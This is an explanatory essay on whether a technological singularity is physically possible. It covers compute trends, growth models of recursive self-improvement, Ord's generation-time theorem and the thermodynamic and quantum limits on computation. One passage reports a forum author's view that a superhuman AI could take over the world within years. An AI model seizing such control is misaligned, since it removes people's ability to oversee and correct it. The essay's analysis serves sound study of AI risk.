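# Whether a technological singularity is physically possible: computing paradigms and the limits on progress

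## The argument and the terms it uses

The technological singularity is a hypothetical runaway acceleration of technology, so fast that people could no longer follow or control it. Most versions depend on artificial intelligence (AI). Once machines can design machines, each AI system could help build a more capable successor, a loop known as recursive self-improvement, and each cycle might take less time than the last. Whether this could happen is partly a question about physics, because computers take up space, use power and give off heat. One sceptical argument starts from the physics and concludes that a singularity is possible in principle but unlikely, because the computers it would need are too far beyond those that exist.

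The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. A colleague later recalled that in the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of progress "approaching some essential singularity" in human history. The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that outdoes any human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so Good expected an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, tied the word singularity to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), defines the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep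 that it transforms human life irreversibly.

Hardware mattered to these forecasts from the start. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to do a great many things in parallel, even if its circuits were a million times faster than neurons. Vinge based the 2005–2030 window largely on the steady improvement of computers, but also described how the forecast could fail. At a workshop in 1992, some participants estimated that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. A few suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If those few were right, Vinge wrote, hardware growth might level off before computers matched the brain, and "we might never see a Singularity".

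### Compute and how people count it

Compute is the amount of calculation available. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an introduction to the subject, uses the word for both a number of operations and the number performed per unit of time. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point.

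The H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can on paper do 1,979 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at low precision, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the growth of AI. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, which produced the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One H100 would need about 8,000 years for that run at its paper speed. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate and could do it in two days at paper speed, though real chips run well below that. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. At paper speed, all of it together would need more than five months for a run a thousand times larger than Grok 4's.

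Epoch AI finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or an order of magnitude every 17 months. The two minorities at the 1992 workshop disagreed by seven orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million, which growth at that rate would cover in ten years. Saying that a singularity needs an enormous amount of compute is therefore a weak objection unless the sceptic can also show that the growth will stop.

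This growth might slow. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace a tenfold improvement takes nearly six years. Much of the rest of the growth must have come from buying more chips and running them for longer, and the money for that can run out long before computing reaches any physical limit.

A count of computation alone misses improvements in software. If a new training method reaches the same ability with a third of the calculation, a laboratory that adopts it can do as much as if it had three times the chips. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess that training efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is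 between twofold and fiftyfold. Software alone would increase effective compute tenfold in a little over three years at the low end of that range, and in about seven months at the high end. The post calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", which seems fair.

A computing paradigm is a basic way of building computers. Vacuum tubes and silicon chips are two examples. Quantum computers, which calculate with the quantum states of objects such as atoms or tiny circuits, would be a third if they came into general use. An engineering limit applies only to a particular paradigm. For example, vacuum tubes were bulky, hot and prone to burning out, and engineers overcame these problems by changing to transistors. A physical limit comes from the laws of nature and holds for every possible computer.

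The Landauer limit falls between the two, and much of the sceptical argument depends on it. It is the least energy that erasing one bit of information must release as heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. But the limit applies only to erasing, and a computer could in principle work without erasing any bits. Designs that attempt this are called reversible computing.

### Allowed, buildable and likely

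People who argue about the singularity often confuse three claims: that the laws of physics allow a machine of a certain power, that engineers could build it by a certain date, and that they probably will. The third claim implies the second, and the second implies the first, but neither implication holds in reverse.

Good's own forecast shows that whether a machine is physically possible and when it will be built are separate questions. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so he was wrong about the date, but that is not evidence about whether physics allows such a machine. Conversely, a calculation that matter could in principle support a very large number of operations a second does not show when anyone will have such a computer, or whether anyone will pay for it.

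Vinge offered an argument linking the first claim to the last, which was that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He reasoned that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a country which forbade it would only ensure that someone else got there first. This may correctly explain why countries would pursue the technology, but it doesn't address how long the engineering would take, which a forecast with a date must also account for.

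### The five steps

Set out as strictly as it will go, the sceptical argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A singularity needs vastly more compute than exists today.
2. Today's chips have a ceiling, and the ceiling is too low to supply that compute.
3. Only a new computing paradigm, such as quantum or reversible computing, would lift the ceiling.
4. Each paradigm meets a new limit, and passing it costs time.
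5. So a godlike singularity, in which a machine's abilities have no limit that matters to humans, is possible but unlikely.

The steps look as if they follow from one another, and whether they do depends on how one reads several of the words.

"Vastly" has no number attached. A machine that matches one brain is more than twenty orders of magnitude less powerful than one that matches Kurzweil's forecast for the end of this century, nonbiological intelligence trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence. The first premise is far more likely to hold for the second machine than for the first. "Compute" could also mean either raw or effective compute. If a singularity needs effective compute, better software could supply some of it, so a limit on chips would not settle whether a singularity is possible. The argument works only if "compute" means raw compute throughout.

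"Ceiling" is also ambiguous. The Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit, but it doesn't limit how many bits a civilisation can erase if it has enough power stations. For ordinary chips, the second premise therefore needs a further claim about how quickly the supply of electricity and the number of factories can grow.

The word "only" makes the third premise a strong claim. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* names three feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion: AI that writes better AI software, AI that designs better chips, and AI and robots that build more chips. A new paradigm belongs to the second loop. Defending the "only" therefore requires showing that the other two loops would fall short and that silicon design has too little room left to improve.

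The fourth premise seems to me—or rather, to anyone who reads it beside the fifth—to carry less than it appears to.

The argument relies on lost time, which prevents a runaway only if each turn of self-improvement has to include it. The generation time is how long one turn takes. If every turn had to wait ten years for a new kind of hardware, the generation time could never drop below ten years and there would be no runaway. But if AI systems can get through many turns on the chips they already have, a ten-year wait for the next computing paradigm may come too late to matter.

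The conclusion should also specify a date. A delay of twenty years makes a singularity by 2040 much less likely but barely changes the odds of one by 2200. And because "godlike" is such a high standard, the conclusion could be true even if machines far exceeded human abilities. Forethought similarly notes that progress goes to infinity only in simplified models, and that real progress would eventually meet limits. Someone can accept that and still expect an intelligence explosion.

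### A version from LessWrong

*Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* (Noosphere89, 2022) contains most of this argument. Its pseudonymous author posted it on 23 July 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers who worry about risks from AI. The post revisits a classification that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published in 2007 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky sorted believers in a singularity into three schools: those who expected smoothly accelerating change, those who expected a future that human minds could not predict, and those who expected an intelligence explosion. According to LessWrong's *Singularity* page, the term is mostly used on the forum in the third sense. Noosphere89 judged that the first two schools had done best and that the third had turned out "interestingly wrong".

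Noosphere89's reason was hardware: the post held that compute matters more for intelligence than clever algorithms do, and that ordinary chips are within reach of the Landauer limit. It estimated that at this limit a 300-watt personal computer might do perhaps one order of magnitude more computation than a brain. Quantum computers escape the limit because they work reversibly, and Noosphere89 put their bound some 35 orders of magnitude higher, but thought they were coming too slowly to help. An AI somewhat cleverer than people would therefore have to acquire energy and machines, and could not multiply its intelligence many times over in minutes or weeks. In the discussion below the post, Noosphere89 called the Landauer limit "a firebreak for fast-takeoff", where a fast takeoff is a jump to superhuman ability in a very short time.

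Noosphere89 also said the argument would fail if quantum or reversible computers became practical and companies reliably trained AI on them, but doubted that such machines would be practical before 2100.

So far this is close to the first three premises and part of the fourth, but the conclusion is quite different. Noosphere89 called superintelligence nearly inevitable, expected AI to change the world so much within 50 to 100 years that "singularity" would be a fair word for it, and thought the end of the century would be "very weird". "Slow" is also relative here. Noosphere89 allowed that a superhuman AI could take over the world in several years, and put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 30–60%. Noosphere89 used the hardware premises to reach a conclusion about speed. Concluding that a singularity is "unlikely" requires a further reason to think that slow progress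 would stop short of one.

Several readers rejected even the conclusion about speed. One replied that physical bounds are too loose to constrain anything of interest. Another argued that quantum computers are unnecessary because AI training is wasteful enough to leave room for a sudden gain on the chips developers already own. A third pointed out that Noosphere89 had relied on scaling laws, the measured relations between compute and performance, as if they were fixed. An AI might design a system that made better use of each added unit of compute, this reader argued. The last two objections concern the difference between raw and effective compute, and the post doesn't adequately answer them.

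A more recent post, *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), attributes the delay to a different cause, the time training takes. On this account, human researchers contribute less to the delay than training does. Present AI systems reason at 100 to 1,000 times human speed, but they acquire deep new skills only when a developer trains the next model, which takes weeks to months. That is far shorter than any change of computing paradigm, but far longer than the minutes imagined in the most dramatic scenarios. This delay does not depend on the Landauer limit and would exist even if chips could still improve by many orders of magnitude.

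## What would count as a singularity

Whether a delay of weeks or months in each turn of self-improvement would prevent a singularity depends on what the word means, and people use it for very different things. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings, among them accelerating change in general and the moment at which change stops accelerating. The confusion has not gone away. In July 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", while in May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had placed humanity only in its foothills. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, observed that such executives share a word but not a claim. The scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of them had defined it, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

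Four senses bear on the sceptical argument, and different evidence would refute each.

In a literal singularity, some measure of ability, A, would grow to infinity by a finite date. Showing that A has a maximum, or that it cannot grow without limit in that time, is enough to refute the claim. Sandberg included this sense among the nine but noted that few people, if any, find it plausible.

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability that happens because AI systems build better ones. It can end at a plateau, and its best-known advocates expect it to. In Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI, the growth produces minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones and then reaches physical limits. Nobody can test the claim that an explosion will happen without putting a number on "rapid". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of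 a tenfold speed-up, at which AI would advance as far in one year as human researchers alone would have taken it in ten. If AI systems did nearly all AI research but progress continued at its old pace, or sped up but levelled off near human ability, that would not be an intelligence explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, also requires the growth to bring a discontinuity in human history.

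In the prediction sense, a singularity is a point beyond which people cannot forecast events because minds more intelligent than theirs decide what happens. Vinge wrote of science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future". If people could still predict prices, elections and inventions about as well as before, years after machines had overtaken them, then no singularity in this sense would have occurred.

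A godlike singularity requires a machine with no limit that matters to humans. It is therefore impossible if there is even one thing that people badly want and that the machine could not do, however much compute it had.

An objection to one of these definitions often does not apply to the others. Sandberg complained that the word "singularity" had led people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the subject as unphysical.

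### The growth equation

Most models of self-improvement are variations on one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the ability of AI systems, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, k sets the pace, and r measures how strongly present ability feeds into further improvement. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate, and A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate, and growth is slower than exponential. At r = ½, A grows roughly as the square of time. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate, and A reaches infinity in a finite time. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the latest possible time for growth at least this fast, measured from the start at level A₀, as A₀^(1 − r) / (k(r − 1)).

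Economics offers one account of where r comes from. Ord starts from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the growth of ideas depends on the number of researchers, L, and on the ideas already found, A:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

The constant δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive, because the easy ideas go first. With a fixed number of human researchers, A has an exponent of 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth cannot even be exponential. Now let AI do the research, and let A stand for how efficiently it uses its chips. Twice the efficiency means twice as many artificial researchers on the same hardware, so L grows in proportion to A and the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β. In this model r exceeds 1 whenever λ exceeds β, and nobody has to build a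 single new chip. (Estimates of r for real AI research belong with the question of whether a singularity needs new hardware.)

The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same threshold in a different way. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) supposed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, as a better sorting method or a better circuit does. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip performance. If computers add the knowledge at a rate proportional to their own speed, speed becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec thought the multiplying assumption too generous, since new ideas often make old ones obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. He found that growth is only exponential if speed is proportional to knowledge, but that speed still becomes infinite at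 a finite date if it is proportional to the square of knowledge. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) then showed that a singularity occurs if speed is proportional to knowledge raised to any exponent above 1, and that it comes later as the exponent approaches 1.

It would be easy to conclude that everything faster than exponential growth ends in infinity. Ord shows that this is an accident of using powers of A. Let the rate of growth be any function f(A) that stays positive. Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time dA / f(A), and the whole climb takes

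t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

A reaches infinity at t* if and only if this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. The function A log A narrowly fails it. Growth at that rate is doubly exponential, so it eventually overtakes every exponential, but A is finite at every date.

Kurzweil preferred this form. In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec, which both Ord and Sandberg cite, he argued that the value of a network to each user rises only with the logarithm of its size. The total value for n users is then n log n, which grows more slowly than any power of n above 1. He also found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Kurzweil's earlier model avoided infinity by letting the resources for computation grow at a steady exponential rate, independent of knowledge. Sandberg pointed out that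 if better knowledge also increased those resources, as one would expect, the equations would again have a literal singularity.

To show how much the distinction matters, the table compares five growth laws, each starting at A = 1 with an initial growth rate of 10% a year. The factor of 10⁶⁰ comes from the *Epilogue* (2005) to *The Singularity Is Near*, where Kurzweil used it to compare a universe saturated with intelligence to all the human brains then on Earth.

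| Growth law | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Time to grow 10⁶⁰-fold | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = ½ | 612 years | 2 × 10³¹ years | never |
| r = 1 | 69 years | 1,382 years | never |
| A(1 + log A) | 21 years | 49 years | never |
| r = 1.1 | 50 years | just under 100 years | 100 years |
| r = 2 | 10 years | just under 10 years | 10 years |

The logarithmic law never reaches infinity, but it reaches Kurzweil's cosmic figure in half the time that r = 1.1 needs. People would have more reason to worry about living through the logarithmic case, so a proof that growth will not be literally singular is little reassurance.

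### Why the generation time decides the matter

All these equations are smooth, meaning they assume that every improvement feeds back at once. Real self-improvement happens in steps, because somebody or something has to design, train and deploy the next system, and for AI each step may take months. Ord compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap.

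Ord shows that if each generation takes a fixed time, no gain per step is large enough to produce a literal singularity. With r = 2, k = 1 and A starting at 1, the smooth curve reaches infinity at time 1. If improvement instead arrives in steps of length 1, each adding A² to A, then A is only 2 at time 1. Over the next four steps it rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is explosive by any ordinary standard, but A remains finite at every date because each step adds a finite amount and only finitely many steps fit before then.

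The generation time must therefore shrink, and shrinking towards zero is not sufficient. If the turns take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total still grows without limit. If they take ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, infinitely many turns fit into a single year. Ord's theorem is that a self-improving system has a literal singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times of all the turns add up to a finite total
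- the gains of all the turns add up to infinity

If the total time is infinite, only finitely many turns happen before any given date, and each adds a finite gain, so A is still finite at that date. If the total gain is finite, A has a ceiling however many turns there are. If the total time is finite and the total gain is infinite, infinitely many turns finish by a finite date and carry A past every level.

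Neither condition can make up for the other. In one of Ord's examples, each turn multiplies A by 2^A, but there is no singularity because the nth turn takes time 1/n. In another, the nth turn adds only 1/n to A but takes time 1/n^1.01, and A becomes infinite. If the unit of time is a year, this happens after about a century, and one second earlier A has risen by only about 2,200.

World population once followed a curve that was heading for infinity. Sandberg describes several attempts to fit it with the formula C/(T − t), which becomes infinite at date T. The mechanism was plausible, since more people make more inventions, which in turn feed more people. Researchers found that the formula fit well, but actual population has fallen below the curve since about 1970. One later version of the model removes the infinity by limiting how short a human generation can be, but people also began having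 fewer children, for reasons that none of the growth equations included.

### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

In a simple model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the generation time does shrink fast enough. In Ord's version, which uses round numbers, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so the computers would become infinitely fast after four years.

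If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five are unaffected. They take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1½ months, so after 46½ months speed is 32 times the start. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month. At the four-year mark, when speed would have become infinite without the limit, it is 64 times the start. From then on there are twelve doublings a year. Speed is about 262,000 times the start after five years and about a billion times after six, which is still finite.

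Any floor on the doubling time rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but the floor's length determines how much growth can accelerate. With a floor of two years, there would be no acceleration, only a doubling every two years forever. Sceptics therefore need to show that the floor is long, not merely that it exists.

A minimum doubling time is also a stronger assumption than a minimum generation time. If every generation took a month but each brought a larger multiple than the last, doubling times could become arbitrarily short, and growth would outpace any exponential. Growth in any year would still be finite, because the year would contain only twelve generations.

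Solomonoff's own figures were different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that it halves in two once artificial computer scientists match the human ones in capacity. Let c be the size of the whole research community, human and artificial, compared with the human one at the start. Solomonoff derived

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

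where a reflects the four-year halving and R is yearly spending on AI, measured against the initial price of machines equal to the entire human community. The c² makes this a case of r = 2. With R = 1 the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years, with R = 0.1 after 11.11, and with R = 0.01 after 21.51. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays infinity less than fivefold.

Solomonoff, one of the first people to model a singularity, did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and settled for growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of the middle case. He also identified where that growth was most likely to fail. The cost of computing had kept falling only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see several more coming, but admitted that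 for those not yet discovered there was only "a faith based on performance of the past", which is the sceptic's fourth premise.

### Measures that reach infinity harmlessly

So far A has been a stand-in for ability, but whether an infinite A is absurd depends on what A measures. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. A machine that fails once in 100 tasks averages 100 tasks between failures. If its failure rate drops to one in 1,000, the average rises to 1,000. If it stops failing altogether, the average becomes infinite, even though its success rate has only risen from 99.9% to 100%. Physicists call an infinity that comes from the choice of measure a coordinate singularity. The edge of a black hole looked like a real singularity for decades before they understood that it was a coordinate singularity.

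A widely quoted measure of AI progress, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the time horizon, which is roughly the length of task an AI system can complete, measured in human working time. Ord notes that it behaves somewhat like a time between failures. An infinite time horizon would therefore mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in the test, but not unlimited ability. The system might still learn slowly or lack originality, and another system might still be far better.

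The choice of measure also matters when growth stays finite. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating scale. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Whether growth counts as faster than exponential can therefore depend on the scale, but a literal singularity remains one on a logarithmic scale, because if A goes to infinity, so does log A. It would be better to test for an intelligence explosion by counting years of progress saved, or new things machines can do, than by looking at the shape of a curve.

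### From explosion to plateau

A model that ends in infinity can still be right about what comes before. Sandberg compares such models to theories of gravity, which contain singularities but work very well everywhere else. The infinity marks where some other factor must take over. Ord sketches how this might happen in AI, assuming that each cycle of improvement multiplies ability by a constant factor.

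At first, human researchers do all the work and progress is exponential at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the research, the generation time falls towards machine timescales, so the growth rate rises and progress is faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much steeper than before. Finally, ability approaches a ceiling, whether in hardware, algorithms, data or intelligence itself, and growth slows, so the whole curve is S-shaped with an unusually steep middle.

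The floor depends on the loop. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing process takes decades, improving pretraining (the long first stage of training a model) takes months, and improving scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools) takes seconds. But a fixed model that keeps redesigning its own scaffolding will probably run out of useful changes soon, because scaffolding is a small part of what makes AI research go well.

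People living through such a curve could not easily tell where on it they were. On the logistic, the simplest S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling reached, so at 1% of the ceiling it is only 1% below that of a pure exponential. Acceleration is just as hard to interpret. Ord points out that if some measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, continuing the pattern indefinitely would give growth like e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This never becomes infinite, though an observer might suspect a literal singularity from the first few months. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future course of the loop, so no finite run of data can settle it.

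Evidence against an intelligence explosion is easier to imagine. In a talk, Vinge (2005) suggested a "Murphy's Law" under which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Exponentially better chips would then give only linear progress. The symptoms he listed included failing software projects and hardware demand that lagged behind Moore's law. Demand now looks strong, since compute for frontier models is growing fivefold a year. This growth shows that developers will pay for more compute, but it does not yet show that improvements in AI are driving further improvements.

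### A future that people cannot predict

The prediction sense has a strong and a weak version. The strong version, as Yudkowsky summarizes it for MIRI, holds that the future after a superhuman intelligence arrives is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as clever as it is to know what it would do. The argument draws an analogy with the chess computer Deep Blue, since you would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move.

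The chess example works against the conclusion. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but, as *Vingean uncertainty* on LessWrong points out, they knew it would try to win. People can be less sure of a clever agent's actions and more sure of where those actions will lead. Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, which is compatible with this point because the proof does not cover outcomes. However, the programmers knew Deep Blue's goal because they had built it to win at chess. If nobody knows a machine's goals, the outcome is as hard to predict as its actions.

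Vinge's own version was weaker. He explained in 2005 that he had taken the word from mathematics and physics. In his mathematical sense, some regularity is lost at a singularity, but nothing has to become infinite. In his physical sense, the rules change there and what lies beyond is harder to know. Since that difficulty is a matter of degree, this kind of singularity has no sharp date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by The Week, compares it to falling into a black hole, where someone can cross the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns, without noticing any change. Kurzweil used the same image to argue that people can reason about what lies beyond the singularity, as physicists reason about black holes without having visited one.

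The senses also conflict with one another. Kurzweil forecast a civilisation capable of 10⁶⁰ calculations a second by 2099, and anyone who accepts that figure has rejected the strong prediction sense. Yudkowsky noted that extending today's hardware trends past the arrival of superhuman AI is also hard to reconcile with an intelligence explosion, which would break those trends.

### What physics rules out

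Physics rules out a literal singularity in anything that uses up space, energy or time. A civilisation with finite energy and finite reach can perform only so many operations per second and store only so many bits, and a generation that includes even one physical operation cannot take zero time. Sandberg points out that even if a civilisation spreads into space at the speed of light, the volume within its reach grows only as the cube of the time, so exponential growth in resources must eventually slow down. Kurzweil wrote in the *Epilogue* that his Singularity does not reach infinite levels of computation, memory or anything else measurable, and put the capacity of the universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations a second. The only way around this limit that he allowed was to create and colonise other universes, which he called speculative. These limits do not apply to a measure such as the time between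 failures, because an infinite value would not require infinite resources.

None of this counts against an intelligence explosion, whose significance depends on how far above human ability it stops. The human brain shows that matter can support human-level intelligence, and no known physical law sets the ceiling there. Arguments against an intelligence explosion therefore have to rest on engineering, economics, or diminishing returns to research.

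A singularity cannot be a point beyond which nothing about a superintelligence's behaviour is predictable. People can safely predict that it will not send a signal faster than light, even if they cannot outthink it. How many useful predictions they could still make depends on the people and machines involved, and cannot be determined from physics alone.

It is harder to say what would count as a singularity in the godlike sense. A finite machine might qualify, since, as Kurzweil remarked, finite capabilities might look infinite to minds like ours. Speed alone is not enough. Vinge distinguished a human-like mind running very fast, which he called weak superhumanity, from a mind of a better kind, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight. Similarly, Ord argues that even with unlimited compute, present kinds of AI might still do poorly where there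 is no clear way to score an answer.

No machine could meet this definition if it is taken strictly. The speed of light would still prevent someone from getting a reply by tomorrow from a colony around another star, and that limit matters to at least one human. The sceptical argument's claim that a godlike singularity is possible must therefore rest on a looser definition, an outcome with no limit on the things most people care about, such as curing diseases or winning wars, which the speed of light does not rule out.

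## The limits that physics sets on any computer

Besides the speed of light, physics limits how little heat a computer can give off, how many operations it can do in a second, how much data it can store, and how much matter it can pack into one place before collapsing under its own gravity. Physicists have put numbers on all of these limits, which are so far apart that any argument from "the limits of physics" depends on which one is meant. The Landauer limit, which concerns heat, leaves room for about 22 more doublings of the energy efficiency of 2025's chips. For a computer with the mass of the Earth, the limit on operations per second is about 190 doublings above the speed of a large supercomputer.

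### Heat from erased bits

The Landauer limit on the heat released by erasing one bit is

E ≥ kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings, measured from absolute zero. *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* (Markov, 2014) gives this energy as 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and notes that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

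The limit follows from physical laws being one-to-one, which means that the exact state of everything now could have come from only one earlier state. Erasing a bit leaves a memory cell at 0 whether it previously held 0 or 1, so the difference between the two cases must survive outside the cell, in the random motion of nearby molecules. This raises the entropy, or disorder, of the surroundings by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means heat of at least kT ln 2.

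Von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must give off this much heat, but Rolf Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must do so (Lloyd, 2000, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*). A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information and can in principle run without giving off heat. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, does lose information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. Reversible computing avoids the limit by using only operations that lose no information.

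Although the limit is proportional to temperature, cooling a computer on Earth doesn't lower the total energy needed to erase a bit. At 30 kelvins instead of 300, each erased bit gives off a tenth of the heat, but even a perfect refrigerator must use nine times that much energy to move the heat into room-temperature surroundings, so the total is unchanged. A computer in deep space could use less energy because its surroundings are already cold.

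Forethought converts the limit into FLOP per joule. One joule is enough for at most 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes two numbers as input and outputs one, so it erases about eight bits, which Forethought rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. This gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, compared with roughly 10¹³ for the chips of 2025, a difference of about three million times, or 22 doublings.

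Ten erasures per operation is an optimistic assumption, because a conventional circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers contains hundreds of gates, many of which discard information every time they run. At 1,000 erasures per operation, the ceiling would be 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per joule, only 15 doublings away. The formula also omits the energy needed to move information. Markov reports that conventional chips lose 30–60% of their energy in wires and the repeaters that boost signals along them.

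In the LessWrong post *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, Noosphere89 estimates that a 300-watt computer at the limit might do about ten times as much as a brain. The result depends heavily on how the energy used in computing is counted. At Forethought's conversion of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, 300 watts would allow about 10²² FLOP a second. Forethought also puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP, which over 30 years is about 10¹⁵ a second. On these figures the computer would match about nine million brains.

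The two estimates differ because Noosphere89's assumes that the brain is already close to the limit. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 300-watt machine has 15 times the power. If the brain has almost no inefficiency left to remove, the machine can do only about ten times the work. People have long disputed whether the brain is that efficient. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* is a reply to the blogger Jacob Cannell, who had attacked Yudkowsky for placing the brain about six orders of magnitude short of the limit. Cannell argued that a synapse, the junction between two neurons, does an analogue multiplication, which needs far more energy than flipping a switch, and that wiring uses most of the energy.

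Forethought's figures agree with Yudkowsky's. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP a second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, nearly six orders of magnitude below the ceiling. Cannell may be right that nobody can build a useful computer near that ceiling. But an argument based on the energy used by synapses and wires depends on how a machine is laid out, and kT ln 2 does not include that energy. Noosphere89's "firebreak" therefore depends on an engineering claim as well as on the Landauer limit.

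### Operations per second

The Landauer limit concerns the energy that a computer turns into heat. The Margolus–Levitin bound depends instead on the energy that a computer contains. It says that a system with average energy E needs at least a time

t ≥ h / 4E

to change from one state into another that a measurement could tell apart from it with certainty. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E counts only energy above the lowest level the system can have. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so the bound limits how fast any computer can flip one.

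Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, gave a short proof. A quantum state is a sum of parts, each with a definite energy Eₙ and a weight pₙ, and each part oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. After a time t, the overlap between the new state and the old one is

S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−2πiEₙt/h)

The two states are perfectly distinguishable when S is zero. For any x that is not negative, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every part of the sum shows that

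Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

where Re and Im are the real and imaginary parts. If S is zero, both parts are zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t cannot be less than h/4E. In plainer terms, the parts have to drift out of step before they can cancel, and they drift slowly when there is little energy.

An older bound had the same form but used the spread of the energy instead of its average. A system with little energy on average can have an enormous spread, so the older bound allowed such a system to change state very quickly. The new bound rules this out. Levitin and Toffoli (2009) later showed in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* that a bound combining the two is tight, and that certain states attain both bounds exactly when the average equals the spread.

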